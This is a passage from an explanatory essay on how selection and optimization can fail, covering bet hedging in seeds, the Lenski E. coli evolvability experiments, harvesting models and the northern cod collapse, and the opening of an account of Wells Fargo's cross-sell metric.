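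This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence for an evolutionary origin. The sample was small, the total payout was around $20 a person, and neither group behaved exactly as the model predicted. The effect also appeared only among people who said they had used a strategy, and 44% of participants reported finding a pattern in a random sequence. People's habit of looking for patterns could produce much of the mixing, regardless of the risks their ancestors shared.

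### Two ferries

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) argues that rational agents can die out because they all take the same risk. In its example, passengers must choose between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one. Every rational passenger boards the sound ferry, while irrational passengers board both. Some irrational passengers survive as long as either ferry stays afloat, but all the rational ones drown if the sound ferry sinks.

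In each period of the formal model, entrepreneurs choose between two technologies, exactly one of which fails and eliminates its users. Technology A succeeds with probability P, which is above one half, so rational entrepreneurs always choose it. They therefore all survive t periods together with probability P^t, which falls towards zero as t grows. An irrational entrepreneur who sometimes chooses B is individually less likely to survive, but in every period some entrepreneurs of that type choose the technology that succeeds, so the type never disappears. Kuhle obtains the same result for investors who all hold the same diversified portfolio and go bankrupt in the same crash.

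The conclusion depends heavily on assuming infinitely many entrepreneurs. Suppose P is 0.9 and 1,000 irrational entrepreneurs each choose by tossing a fair coin. Half of them fail in a typical period, and the chance that any remain after 20 periods is about 1 in 1,000. The rational group has a 12% chance of lasting that long. Kuhle's entrepreneurs cannot recover from heavy losses as seeds and nesting animals can, because surviving entrepreneurs do not multiply.

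Kuhle's rational agents also care only about their own survival. An agent who wanted some members of its type to survive would have a good reason to randomize, and would be just as rational. The model therefore shows only that maximizing each individual's safety can be a poor way to preserve a type, not that selection eliminates rationality.

### Small populations and rare disasters

Geometric-mean fitness can also mislead when populations are finite. It describes growth over a very long time, but real populations consist of whole organisms and can die out by chance. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. In three of their cases, good and bad years were equally likely and the geometric mean was 0.775, so all three populations would eventually die out. The growth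 factors were 0.8 and 0.75 in the steadiest case and 1.2 and 0.5 in the most variable. From about generation 15 onwards, the most variable population was the most likely to have survived, presumably because a run of good years could rebuild it for a while.

Okabe and colleagues also compared a bet hedger with a specialist. The hedger's growth factor was 0.8 or 0.79, depending on the year, while the specialist's was 1.0 or 0.6. The hedger had the higher geometric mean and was more likely to survive for the first 30 generations or so, but after about 40 generations the specialist had a slight advantage. The differences were extremely small and both populations were dying out, so the result only qualifies the case for the geometric mean, which Okabe and colleagues still regard as a useful guide.

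Growth and safety can also conflict in a population that is doing well. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (Okabe and Yoshimura, 2022) considers a cabbage butterfly that divides her eggs between a rich habitat, where grazing animals sometimes destroy nearly all of them, and a poor but safe one. Putting 62% of the eggs in the rich habitat gives the highest geometric mean, but putting 41% there minimizes the chance that the population will fall to a very low number after a long time. With the safer mix, the population grows by about 36% per generation instead of 45%. By the same criterion, the best choice with the coin that lands heads 60% of the time is not to bet at all.

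Population size can even reverse the direction of selection. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024) simulated bet hedging in *Beyond the (geometric) mean* and found that it could be harmful in small populations and beneficial in larger ones. They found this reversal under realistic conditions for a poppy with variable germination times and for a bacterium that can survive antibiotics. Okabe and colleagues report that the reversal happens at a population of around 100 when the two types' geometric means differ by about 0.01.

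One likely explanation is timing. A hedger grows more slowly in every good year and benefits only when a bad one arrives, and in a small population, chance may eliminate one of the types before then. Stearns (2000) warned that where very bad years are rare, risk-prone strategies could lead for hundreds or even thousands of generations. Suppose the seeds in the earlier example face a drought only once a century on average. The best share to germinate is then about 99%. A lineage that germinates everything has an even chance of getting through 69 years without a drought, and if it does, it will be twice the size of its cautious rival. It will still die in the first drought, but an observer with 50 years of records might well conclude that it had the better strategy.

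### The seed and the lineage

In the original example, with droughts in half of all years, a seed that germinates leaves five seeds on average and a dormant one leaves 0.8. Dormancy is therefore a mistake if the agent is the seed and its objective is the expected number of seeds it leaves next year, but keeping 54% of the seeds dormant is optimal if the agent is the lineage and its objective is long-run growth. Brennan and Lo suggest that such behaviour may be viewed as a primitive form of altruism, since it is worse for the individual but helps the population survive.

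Dormancy is not a sacrifice if a seed's success is measured by its descendants' share of the whole lineage instead of their absolute number. When 46% of seeds germinate, a good year multiplies the lineage by 5 and a drought multiplies it by about 0.43. A germinated seed's 10 offspring in a good year are therefore worth 10/5, or 2, relative to the average seed, and it leaves nothing in a drought, so its expected value is 1. A dormant seed is worth 0.8/5, or 0.16, in a good year and 0.8/0.43, or about 1.84, in a drought, which also averages 1. A seed that maximized its expected share of the lineage would therefore do equally well by germinating or staying dormant. This equality is Brennan and Lo's general condition for the best mix.

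So the plant's behaviour fits both a lineage that maximizes growth over many years and a seed that maximizes its relative share over one year. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* makes a similar point about groups, which can seem to be the unit of selection even when selection acts only on individuals.

In either case, this is as-if maximization. An investor can decide how much growth to give up for safety, but as Okabe and Yoshimura observe, a biological system has no agent that can make that choice. Plants inherit a tendency to germinate some share of their seeds, and droughts eliminate lineages that germinate too large a share.

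## Bacteria that led early and died out

A lineage can also die out in an environment that never changes, because an early improvement may rule out better ones later.

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put genetically identical *Escherichia coli* bacteria into 12 flasks of dilute glucose. Each day his team moved 1% of every population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiplied about a hundredfold, which took roughly seven generations. The team also froze samples every 500 generations, according to the US National Science Foundation's *E. coli Offers Insight to Evolution*. Frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so researchers can make a strain compete with its ancestors.

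Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, studied one of the 12 populations. At generation 500 it contained several competing types. One type carried particular mutations in two stretches of DNA, *topA* and *rbs*, and had taken over the flask by generation 1,500. The other types died out. The researchers thawed the sample from generation 500 and picked four clones, each grown from a single cell. They called the two clones with the successful pair of mutations "eventual winners" and the other two "eventual losers".

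### Which bacteria were ahead

To compare two strains, researchers mix them in equal amounts and let them grow together for a day. A harmless genetic marker makes one strain form red colonies and the other white, so counting colonies before and after shows how much each has grown. The Barrick Lab's *Competition Assays for Evolvability Lines* defines relative fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates. Each growth rate is the logarithm of the factor by which a strain multiplied.

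The New York Times (2011) reported that the team expected the eventual winners to be ahead already and ran the comparison only for thoroughness. All four clones were 13% to 23% fitter than the original 1988 strain, but the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. At that difference, a winner multiplies about 75-fold in the time a loser multiplies 100-fold. Woods and colleagues calculated that a constant deficit of this size would have driven the winners extinct in about 350 generations. They also tested whether the winners did better when rare, which could have protected them, and found no evidence that they did.

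### Replaying evolution

The winners might have been lucky and acquired very good mutations just in time, or they might have had more room to improve. To find out, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four clones and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had coexisted in the original flask.

Each new population began as an even mix of red and white versions of the same clone. When a helpful mutation arose in a red cell, red cells spread through the flask, and the timing and speed of these shifts indicated how beneficial the first successful mutations were. Their benefit was about 1.8 percentage points larger in the winners' populations than in the losers', which still left the winners about 4.5% behind.

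After 883 generations, the researchers took one random clone from each population and ran competitions between the two groups. The winners' descendants were now 2.1% fitter on average (p = 0.024). In *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, Ferrare and Good (2024) converted the results into differences in growth per generation. On that scale, the winners went from 4.4% behind to 1.4% ahead, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.6% for the final lead.

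Accounts differ on how often the slower clones overtook the faster ones. Akst, in *Evolvability, observed*, writes that the slower clones' populations "almost always came out on top". Science News' *In evolution, last really can be first* reports that they generally overtook, "but not every time". Woods and colleagues themselves emphasize the average and add that not every descendant of a winner could beat every descendant of a loser.

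The replays are good evidence that the winners had more capacity to improve, which biologists call *evolvability*, but weaker evidence that they were bound to take over. In the replays, the two types evolved in separate flasks, so the slower one could not be crowded out while it caught up. In the original flask it had to survive for hundreds of generations beside a faster rival, which probably also took some luck.

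### How one mutation blocked another

The losers also carried a mutated version of *topA*, named *topA1*. Its mutation changed the amino acid right next to the one changed in the winners' protein. The protein controls how tightly the bacterium's DNA is wound, which affects the activity of many genes.

The important difference between winners and losers involved later mutations in *spoT*, another gene that regulates many others. A *spoT* mutation had spread through the winning lineage in the original population, and it raises the 1988 strain's fitness by about 9%. Woods and colleagues sequenced the gene in the 40 clones from the end of the replays and found mutations in six of the 20 descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. A gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

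They then tested the explanation directly by inserting the original *spoT* mutation into one winner and one loser. It helped the winner a great deal but had no significant effect on the loser. To isolate the cause, they repeated the test in the 1988 strain with only one of the two *topA* mutations added. The *spoT* mutation was still fully beneficial with the winners' version, but lost most or all of its benefit with *topA1*.

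So the difference came from the losers' version of *topA*, which made *spoT* useless and left their descendants with only smaller improvements. The winners' version did not make *spoT* more useful. Like Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper, the losers had climbed towards a lower peak.

This explains only part of what happened. On its own, *topA1* is less beneficial than the winners' version, so other mutations must account for at least part of the losers' early lead. Since only six of the 20 winning clones had acquired a *spoT* mutation, other interactions between genes probably contributed to the comeback. A higher mutation rate is unlikely to explain it, because four sequenced clones descended from winners had gained a total of 16 mutations during the replays, compared with 15 in four clones descended from losers.

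### Why selection can favour the capacity to improve

A cell's descendants inherit its version of *topA*, which affects which later mutations will help them. When a descendant of a winner acquires a useful *spoT* mutation, it outgrows its neighbours and spreads its *topA* mutation too. Biologists call this *second-order selection*. It favours a version of a gene for the later improvements it allows as well as for its immediate effect on growth, and it doesn't require bacteria to plan ahead.

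For this to work, the slower type must survive until the improvements arrive, which is much easier in a large population. If the two types start out equally common and the slower one stays 6.3% less fit, it will make up only about one cell in 6,000 after 30 days, or about 200 generations. In a flask of several hundred million bacteria, that still leaves tens of thousands of cells in which a helpful mutation could occur. In a population of a thousand, the slower type would be down to one cell in about three weeks.

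The population must also produce helpful mutations so often that several lineages are improving at once. If such mutations were rare, the faster-growing type could take over the flask before the lineages' capacity to improve made a difference. Asexual reproduction also matters, because it keeps a gene together with the later mutations that it makes useful. Sex shuffles genes, so a helpful mutation may spread without the gene that made it useful.

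Ferrare and Good calculated when selection favours a mutation that affects how its carriers' descendants evolve. In large asexual populations, a mutation that makes future improvements bigger can spread even if it immediately reduces fitness by more than a typical helpful mutation increases it. Changing the size of future improvements generally matters more than changing how often they occur, and a modest increase in size can have the same effect as raising the mutation rate many times over.

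However, selection in their model has a short horizon. A lineage's fate usually depends on the next handful of mutations, and in simulations an advantage that lasted for only two or three mutations was nearly as valuable as a permanent one. Selection can even favour a dead-end mutation, after which no further improvement is possible, if its immediate benefit is at least about 40% of the fittest individuals' lead over the population's average. Once the dead end has taken over, adaptation stops. This can happen even in the large populations that can tolerate a short-term loss of fitness for the sake of later gains.

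### Later tests

Another of Lenski's 12 populations shows how long bacteria can take to evolve a useful ability. The liquid in the flasks contains about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, but the original bacteria could not feed on citrate in the flasks. Only this population evolved the ability to do so, after about 31,500 generations. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) inserted a working copy of the first mutation this ability required into the 1988 strain and 23 later ones.

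In the 1988 strain, the citrate mutation raised fitness by about 1%, which is close to the smallest difference such tests can detect. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. Leon and colleagues conclude that bacteria with more beneficial mutations for using glucose first outcompeted those with the citrate mutation, and that some lineages then evolved in ways that made it harmful. The citrate mutation succeeded only after other mutations had made it beneficial again and adaptation had slowed, so early citrate users had time to improve before faster-growing rivals eliminated them. Strong competition delayed this population's access to a large food supply for tens of thousands of generations.

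Some slower strains may also catch up because they have more left to gain. Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025) note in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* that fitter microbes tend to have less capacity to improve. This could account for some of the narrowing gap in the 2011 experiment, but it does not explain why the slower clones then overtook the faster ones, and the *spoT* tests identify a specific cause.

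The clearest newer evidence that selection can build up the capacity to improve comes from environments that keep changing. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that mutates very easily, which let its members change quickly in either direction. The experiment ran for three years, according to the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025).

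Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues found something similar in computer programs that copy themselves with errors (*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, 2024). Some programs evolved so that mutations readily adapted them to environments their ancestors had already met. Others evolved higher mutation rates, which helped in entirely new environments. In both studies the ability to change was useful again and again, so selection could favour it without a long delay. It brought no such regular benefit in Lenski's flasks.

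The 2011 experiment shows that selection can favour the capacity to improve, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. It followed two types in a single population under unusually constant conditions, and the researchers studied that pair closely because the result was so odd. The biologist Michael Desai, who was not involved, told Akst that whether natural populations can select on such differences depends "on a lot of things that we don't understand". *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* notes that biologists still debate whether selection adjusts mutation rates in useful ways.

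### When selection is too strong

The eventual losers' lead was real and their descendants inherited it, but a lead can also come from luck, which they do not inherit. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first appeared in 2025 to examine what happens when selection acts on a lead regardless of its source.

Each individual in the model has an inherited quality equal to its parent's quality plus a random mutation. Its visible trait equals this quality plus random noise that it does not pass on. In every generation, a fixed number of individuals with the highest visible traits reproduce, and each has the same number of offspring. Selection is stronger when fewer individuals reproduce. The basic model assumes that reproduction is asexual, only one trait matters, the environment never changes and extreme noise is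 very rare.

Strengthening selection speeds up adaptation at first, but if the noise is large compared with the effects of mutations, strengthening selection past a certain point slows adaptation down. If the noise is typically three times as large as a mutation's effect, then in the mathematical limit of very large populations, inherited quality improves fastest when the number of parents is the square root of the population size. For a population of a million, that suggests about 1,000 parents. Quality would improve more slowly with either 100,000 or ten.

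This happens because the best inherited quality is extremely rare, and an individual that has it will usually have ordinary luck. That individual will probably be included if 1,000 individuals reproduce, but if only ten do, individuals with good inherited quality and extraordinary luck are likely to take all ten places, and the best genes are lost. Talyigás and colleagues call this "selection of the luckiest" and compare it to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

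Selection that is too strong also reduces diversity. If noise is four times as large as a mutation's effect, two randomly chosen individuals would share an ancestor only about four generations back on average, however large the population.

Talyigás and colleagues found the same pattern with differently shaped noise and with sexual reproduction, but nobody appears to have tested the prediction in living populations. The team suggests testing it by making bacteria swim through a tube and letting different fractions of the best swimmers reproduce. The model predicts no such threshold when the noise is smaller than the effects of mutations, so stronger selection always speeds up adaptation under those conditions.

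That condition may explain why strong selection sometimes helps. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers evolved a yellow fluorescent protein and then selected for a new colour. Proteins that had evolved under strong selection folded more reliably and tolerated mutations better, so they acquired the new colour sooner.

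## Whales and fish harvested to collapse

Whalers and fishers depend for next year's catch on the animals they leave alive, unlike the bacteria in Lenski's flasks, which received fresh glucose every day however much they had eaten the day before. A profitable harvest can destroy the stock in two ways. A sole owner may earn more by selling the animals and investing the money than by leaving them to breed, or many hunters may share a stock, so that none of them gains by sparing animals that others can catch.

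### An owner who prefers the money

The mathematician Colin Clark analysed the sole owner in *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973). Suppose that one firm owns a population of X whales, which would settle at K if nobody hunted it. Each year it grows by

F(X) = rX(1 − X/K),

where r is the growth rate when whales are few. This is called logistic growth. It is fastest at half of K and stops at K, when the whales have filled their habitat.

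The firm can sell any number of whales at a fixed price, and catching them costs nothing. Sparing one more whale raises yearly growth by r(1 − 2X/K), which is the return on leaving it in the sea. The firm compares that return with its *discount rate* δ, the yearly percentage by which a benefit loses value when it is delayed. (A rate of 3% corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.97.) Profit is highest when the two are equal, which gives a best stock of

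X* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

If r is 5%, a firm with a discount rate of zero keeps the population at half its natural maximum. With a discount rate of 3% it keeps a fifth of the maximum, and at 5% or more it keeps nothing.

The table shows why, using the example of 100,000 whales worth $10,000 each. The firm sells the surplus immediately, then sells each year's growth forever. The values are present values, in millions of dollars.

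| Discount rate | Keep 50,000 | Keep 40,000 | Keep 20,000 | Keep none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,750 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 917 | 1,000 | 1,067 | 1,000 |
| 6% | 708 | 800 | 933 | 1,000 |

Killing every whale brings in $1 billion, which earns $60 million a year if invested at 6%. The largest sustainable catch, 1,250 whales a year, brings in $12.5 million.

No market would absorb 100,000 whales at a steady price. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, let the owner's benefit vary non-linearly with the catch and found that extinction could still be the most profitable plan. If a population cannot recover below some minimum size and starts out small enough, this is true at any discount rate, so even a very patient owner may drive it to extinction.

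Costs usually work in the animals' favour, because whales become harder to find as they become scarce. If c(X) is the cost of catching one whale when X remain, and p is the price, the condition for the best stock becomes

F′(X) − c′(X)F(X)/(p − c(X)) = δ.

F′(X) is the same return as before. Since c(X) falls as X rises, c′(X) is negative, and the second term adds to that return because each spared whale makes the others cheaper to catch. Suppose the cost of catching a whale is inversely proportional to the number of whales, at $1,000 when there are 100,000 and $10,000 when there are 10,000. The firm with a 6% discount rate now keeps about 22,000 whales instead of none, and the firm with a 3% rate keeps about 34,000 instead of 20,000. In this version of the model, the owner never hunts below 10,000, where a whale costs as much to catch as it sells for. Extinction becomes profitable only if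 even the last whales sell for more than they cost to catch.

### A stock that nobody owns

Real whalers hunted on the high seas, where nobody owned the whales. Suppose that 100 equal fleets share the population. A fleet that spares a $10,000 whale leaves about 1.05 whales for next year but can expect to catch only a hundredth of them, worth $105. Even a fleet that values next year's money as highly as this year's should therefore kill the whale now, because the other 99 fleets would get most of the benefit of sparing it.

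New fleets join as long as whaling is profitable. With the costs above, they reduce the population to 10,000 whales, where revenue only covers costs. A sole owner with a discount rate of zero would keep the population at 55,000. *The economics of species extinction* (Fraser, Roberts and Brock, 2023) cites Gordon (1954) and Clark (1973) as early examples of this literature.

According to Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, whether open hunting ends in extinction depends only on whether the smallest population that can sustain itself is larger than the smallest one worth hunting. If hunters give up when 10,000 whales remain, the species survives if it can recover from 2,000 but dies out if it needs 15,000.

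Smith (1975), in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, applied similar reasoning to mammoths and other large herd animals. These animals were easy to hunt, valuable and slow to mature, and hunters who did not own them had little reason to avoid waste. This is a plausible explanation for some kill sites, but it cannot show that hunting alone caused the extinctions.

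Selection among fleets makes overharvesting worse, because a fleet that holds back has less money for new ships and still suffers the same collapse as everyone else. Until that collapse, selection favours the fleets with the largest current catches.

### The northern cod

The northern cod of Labrador and eastern Newfoundland went through something like both situations. In the century before 1950, fishermen took about 250,000 tonnes a year without any obvious decline, according to Harris's *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (1990). Powerful trawlers then began to reach the deep water where the cod gather to spawn. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, list 12 foreign fleets that fished the stock in 1968, when the total catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes, of which Canadian boats took only about 120,000.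 International quotas began in 1973 but were so high that the fleets could not fill them, and by 1978 the catch had fallen to about 139,000 tonnes.

In 1977 Canada claimed a fishing zone of 200 nautical miles. This made it nearly the sole owner of the northern cod stock, since on average only 3% to 5% of the stock was outside the zone (Emery 1992, *The Northern Cod Crisis*). The government set a fairly cautious target of catching 16% to 20% of the fishable stock each year, depending on the account. The stock grew, and so did optimism. Companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and processing plants, and in 1982 a federal task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987.

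The quotas depended on estimates of the cod stock, which scientists based mainly on research surveys and on how much commercial trawlers caught for a given effort. The commercial catch rate is a proxy for the size of the stock, and it can stay high while the stock shrinks if crews get better at finding fish. The rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and Baird and colleagues, who worked for the fisheries department, later attributed part of the rise to more efficient fleets. The surveys always implied a smaller stock than the catch rate did. The assessors usually chose a figure midway between the two because they had no justification for giving either more weight.

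The 1986 survey gave an unusually high result. The scientists found it easy to believe because they already suspected that cold water had made the 1984 and 1985 results too low. In 1987 they estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. A later assessment put it at about 60% of that.

Harris, who led an independent review, reported that the real rate of fishing since 1977 had been at least double the target. The stock had grown until 1984 anyway because many young fish had survived. He thought officials might have taken the growing scepticism of inshore fishermen as a warning if they had been less strongly committed to the idea that the policy was working. Inshore catches had fallen from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986.

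By early 1989 the scientists had corrected the error, and the target now implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set the quota at 235,000, a level meant to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size." Emery gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | Quota | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1982 | 230 | 230 |
| 1986 | 266 | 251 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
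| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 to 171 |
| 1992 | 120 | closed in July |

In February 1990 Harris estimated the fishing mortality rate at 0.45 or more, enough to kill about 36% of the fish in a year if nothing else killed them. He urged an immediate cut to 0.30 or less, and to 0.20 (about 18%) as soon as possible. The minister refused to lower that year's quota further because of the hardship it would cause. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a summary evidently written before the collapse, was more hopeful and forecast that the stock would grow if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes.

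Canada also never fully controlled the fishing. It estimated from surveillance that foreign vessels caught 48,900 tonnes just outside its zone in 1991, more than a quarter of the total catch, even though the regional fisheries organization had banned fishing there. The European Community replied that it had a right to fish in international waters and that a ban made no sense while Canada fished the same stock inside its zone.

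By 1992 the estimated weight of spawning cod was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. On 2 July the government announced a moratorium, which was planned for two years but lasted 32.

### Fishing, error and cold water

The evidence that fishing caused the cod collapses is strong. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) concludes that increased fishing mortality caused the declines, and that it kept rising as the populations shrank. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman looked at six collapsed Canadian cod populations and could not detect a shortage of young fish in the generations that mattered most. They calculated that they would almost certainly have noticed an overall drop of 20%. Their result counts against the earlier explanation of Baird and colleagues, who had blamed the falling stock of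 the late 1980s on very few young fish from 1983 and 1984.

The ocean changed too. According to Cyr's *Climate hiccups and fisheries management headaches*, 1991 was the coldest year there since proper monitoring began after the Second World War. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed at about the same time, as did some species that no commercial fishery targeted. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among older cod rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At that peak rate, about 92% would die in a year even without fishing. The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995, three years into the moratorium, which is hard to explain by fishing alone.

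Estimates of natural deaths are uncertain, however, because unreported catches can look much like them, and Harris had found misreporting and discarded fish in the data. Myers and Cadigan (1994) note in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* that an earlier conclusion that natural deaths had risen also assumed survey errors were independent across ages of fish.

A longer record supports a mixture of causes. *Reconciling overfishing and climate change with stock dynamics of Atlantic cod* models the stock from 1505 to 2004. Models that included only fishing fitted the history poorly. A model that combined climate with depensation, meaning that a population grows more slowly per head once it is small, reproduced much of it. The 1996 paper conflicts with this result on depensation, finding that the few remaining cod could still produce plenty of replacements.

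Heavy fishing probably left the stock less able to withstand the cold when it arrived, and the assessment error hid the danger until 1988. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, cautions that the available data do not support every lesson people have drawn from the case. The error cannot excuse the quotas of the last three years. After its scientists had corrected their figures, the government set the 1989 quota at nearly twice the target to hold the stock steady for one more year.

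### The fishery since 2024

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. Cyr writes that the decision followed a new calculation of the threshold for safe fishing, although the stock had not significantly improved. The quota then rose from 18,000 tonnes to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*.

The stock has grown since the reopening. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock rose from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 at the start of 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. The department estimates a 70% probability that the stock is above the threshold for its "Healthy Zone", but cautions that it has repeatedly lowered its thresholds, which makes the stock's status appear to have improved more than the weight of cod alone justifies. Fishing now removes only about 4% of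 older cod a year. If yearly catches reached about 86,000 tonnes, twice the total the government authorized for 2025, the stock would have a 53% chance of shrinking by 2029, compared with 21% if fishing stopped.

The conservation group Oceans North (2026) remains concerned about the latest increase. A separate cod stock off Newfoundland's south coast is still deep in the "critical zone" (Ardis, 2026).

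### Who failed

In Clark's model, the owner may do very well even though the whales disappear, so the collapse of a resource doesn't show that the optimizer failed. The outcome for the owner depends on why the owner discounts at 6%. If other investments pay 6%, selling every whale makes the owner richer than any plan that keeps some. If they pay only 3% and the owner is just impatient, selling everything brings in $1 billion, when the best plan was worth $1.067 billion, and the owner will probably spend the proceeds too. Selection on wealth would favour the first owner over the second, because patience helps agents accumulate wealth.

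Nobody in Newfoundland deliberately cashed in the cod in this way. When the cod vanished, boats and fish plants lost much of their use, and many workers had few other job options. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000) reports that 83% of the province's fishermen had not graduated from secondary school. Emery counts about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers who needed emergency payments, and Cyr estimates that the province lost about 30,000 jobs, or 12% of its workforce.

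People did better if they could switch to another catch, such as snow crab or shrimp, which thrive in cold water. Canada's Auditor General told a parliamentary committee that shellfish made up 81% of the value of all fish landed in Atlantic Canada in 1997 (Desautels, 1999). A review published by the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador found that the unexpected growth in shellfish helped many affected workers stay in the industry.

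Public money supported many of the others. The main aid programme, the Atlantic Groundfish Strategy, had a budget of $1.9 billion. Witnesses quoted by the House of Commons of Canada put its net cost closer to $900 million, after counting the extra tax it brought in. The government had also retired 876 fishing licences for $24.8 million, but *Rationalization and Renewal*, a federal audit, reports that the government recognized the fleet was still too large. Friedman had accepted that a business that does not behave like a maximizer can survive if it gets resources from outside. Here, public money weakened selection against a fleet that had grown too large for the fish stocks.

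### Ownership and local rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that people who share a resource can often protect it themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had fought over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s a local cooperative began to list the places each September and assign them by lot. Every day each boat moves to the next place, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. Cheating is easy to spot, because the fisher whose turn it is will find someone else there.

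These rules divide up fishing places but don't limit the total catch, so Alanya is better evidence that fishers can govern themselves than that they can prevent a collapse. Ostrom also described failures, including Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, where the fleet grew too large. The arrangements that lasted generally had clear boundaries, monitoring and penalties that rose with repeated offences. The northern cod fishery lacked clear boundaries, since foreign boats could wait just outside the Canadian zone.

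Catch shares are a more formal remedy. Each holder owns a fixed percentage of the total quota and so gains if the stock grows. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its previous record. By 2003, collapse was about half as common in fisheries with tradable individual shares as in the rest. This is encouraging, but only 121 of the fisheries had such shares, and a low catch can reflect a strict quota instead of a shortage of fish. Governments also had not chosen those fisheries at random, a problem the researchers tried to reduce by comparing similar fisheries.

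Fixed shares of the quota might not have saved the northern cod. They reduce the incentive to race for fish, but their holders can still deplete a stock if the total quota is too high, and the 1987 estimate would have misled them too. Canada now gives each fleet a percentage of the cod quota, with 70% going to inshore boats under 65 feet, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*. The stock's safety still depends on the total quota. Even secure ownership and a perfect count may not protect slow-growing animals such as whales, because the owner may still earn more by selling them all.

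## Wells Fargo and the count of accounts sold

Thousands of employees at the American bank Wells Fargo worked to raise a statistic, whereas the trawler crews whose catch rate misled Canada's cod scientists were trying to catch fish. The statistic was the *cross-sell metric*, the average number of accounts and other products per customer household, which the bank published from at least 2000 until 2016. It was about 6.2 at the end of 2013.

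A household that chooses to keep its savings, debit card and credit card at one bank probably trusts that bank and will bring it more business. The number of accounts sold was therefore a reasonable proxy for how strong Wells Fargo's customer relationships were. The bank told investors that selling more products to existing customers was "the foundation of our business model".

Most of the facts come from two documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) includes a statement of facts that Wells Fargo accepted as true. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) comes from the bank's independent directors, who had some reason to blame managers rather than themselves, although they also criticize the board.

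### How the targets reached the branches

The bank's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank. Its leaders set a sales plan each year and, until 2013, nearly always raised it. People in the division called these "50/50 plans", because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Regions passed the targets down to branches, and managers ranked employees against one another. Daily scorecards showed each employee's progress. Targets rose further during a campaign called Jump into January. In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report the number of sales.

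Pay depended on sales too, but the sums were modest. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Fear of a bad review or dismissal seems to have mattered more. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of employees who had resigned or lost their jobs over sales misconduct, and found that these employees often blamed pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. The employees may have blamed pressure because it made them look better, but the directors found that other evidence supported their explanation.

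Unwanted accounts also raised later targets, because each plan started from the previous year's total sales. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 accounts, of which customers want 800. If its target rises by 10% a year and demand stays the same, the branch can meet the target only by increasing the number of unwanted accounts from 200 to 300 the next year and 410 the year after.

### What employees did

Some employees forged signatures to open accounts, or created PINs for debit cards that customers had never requested. Others talked customers into accounts they would not use. People at the bank called these practices "gaming". The Community Bank's leaders had known about them since at least 2002, when the bank fired a group of employees at a branch in Colorado. In 2004, an internal investigator projected 680 gaming cases for the year, up from 63 in 2000.

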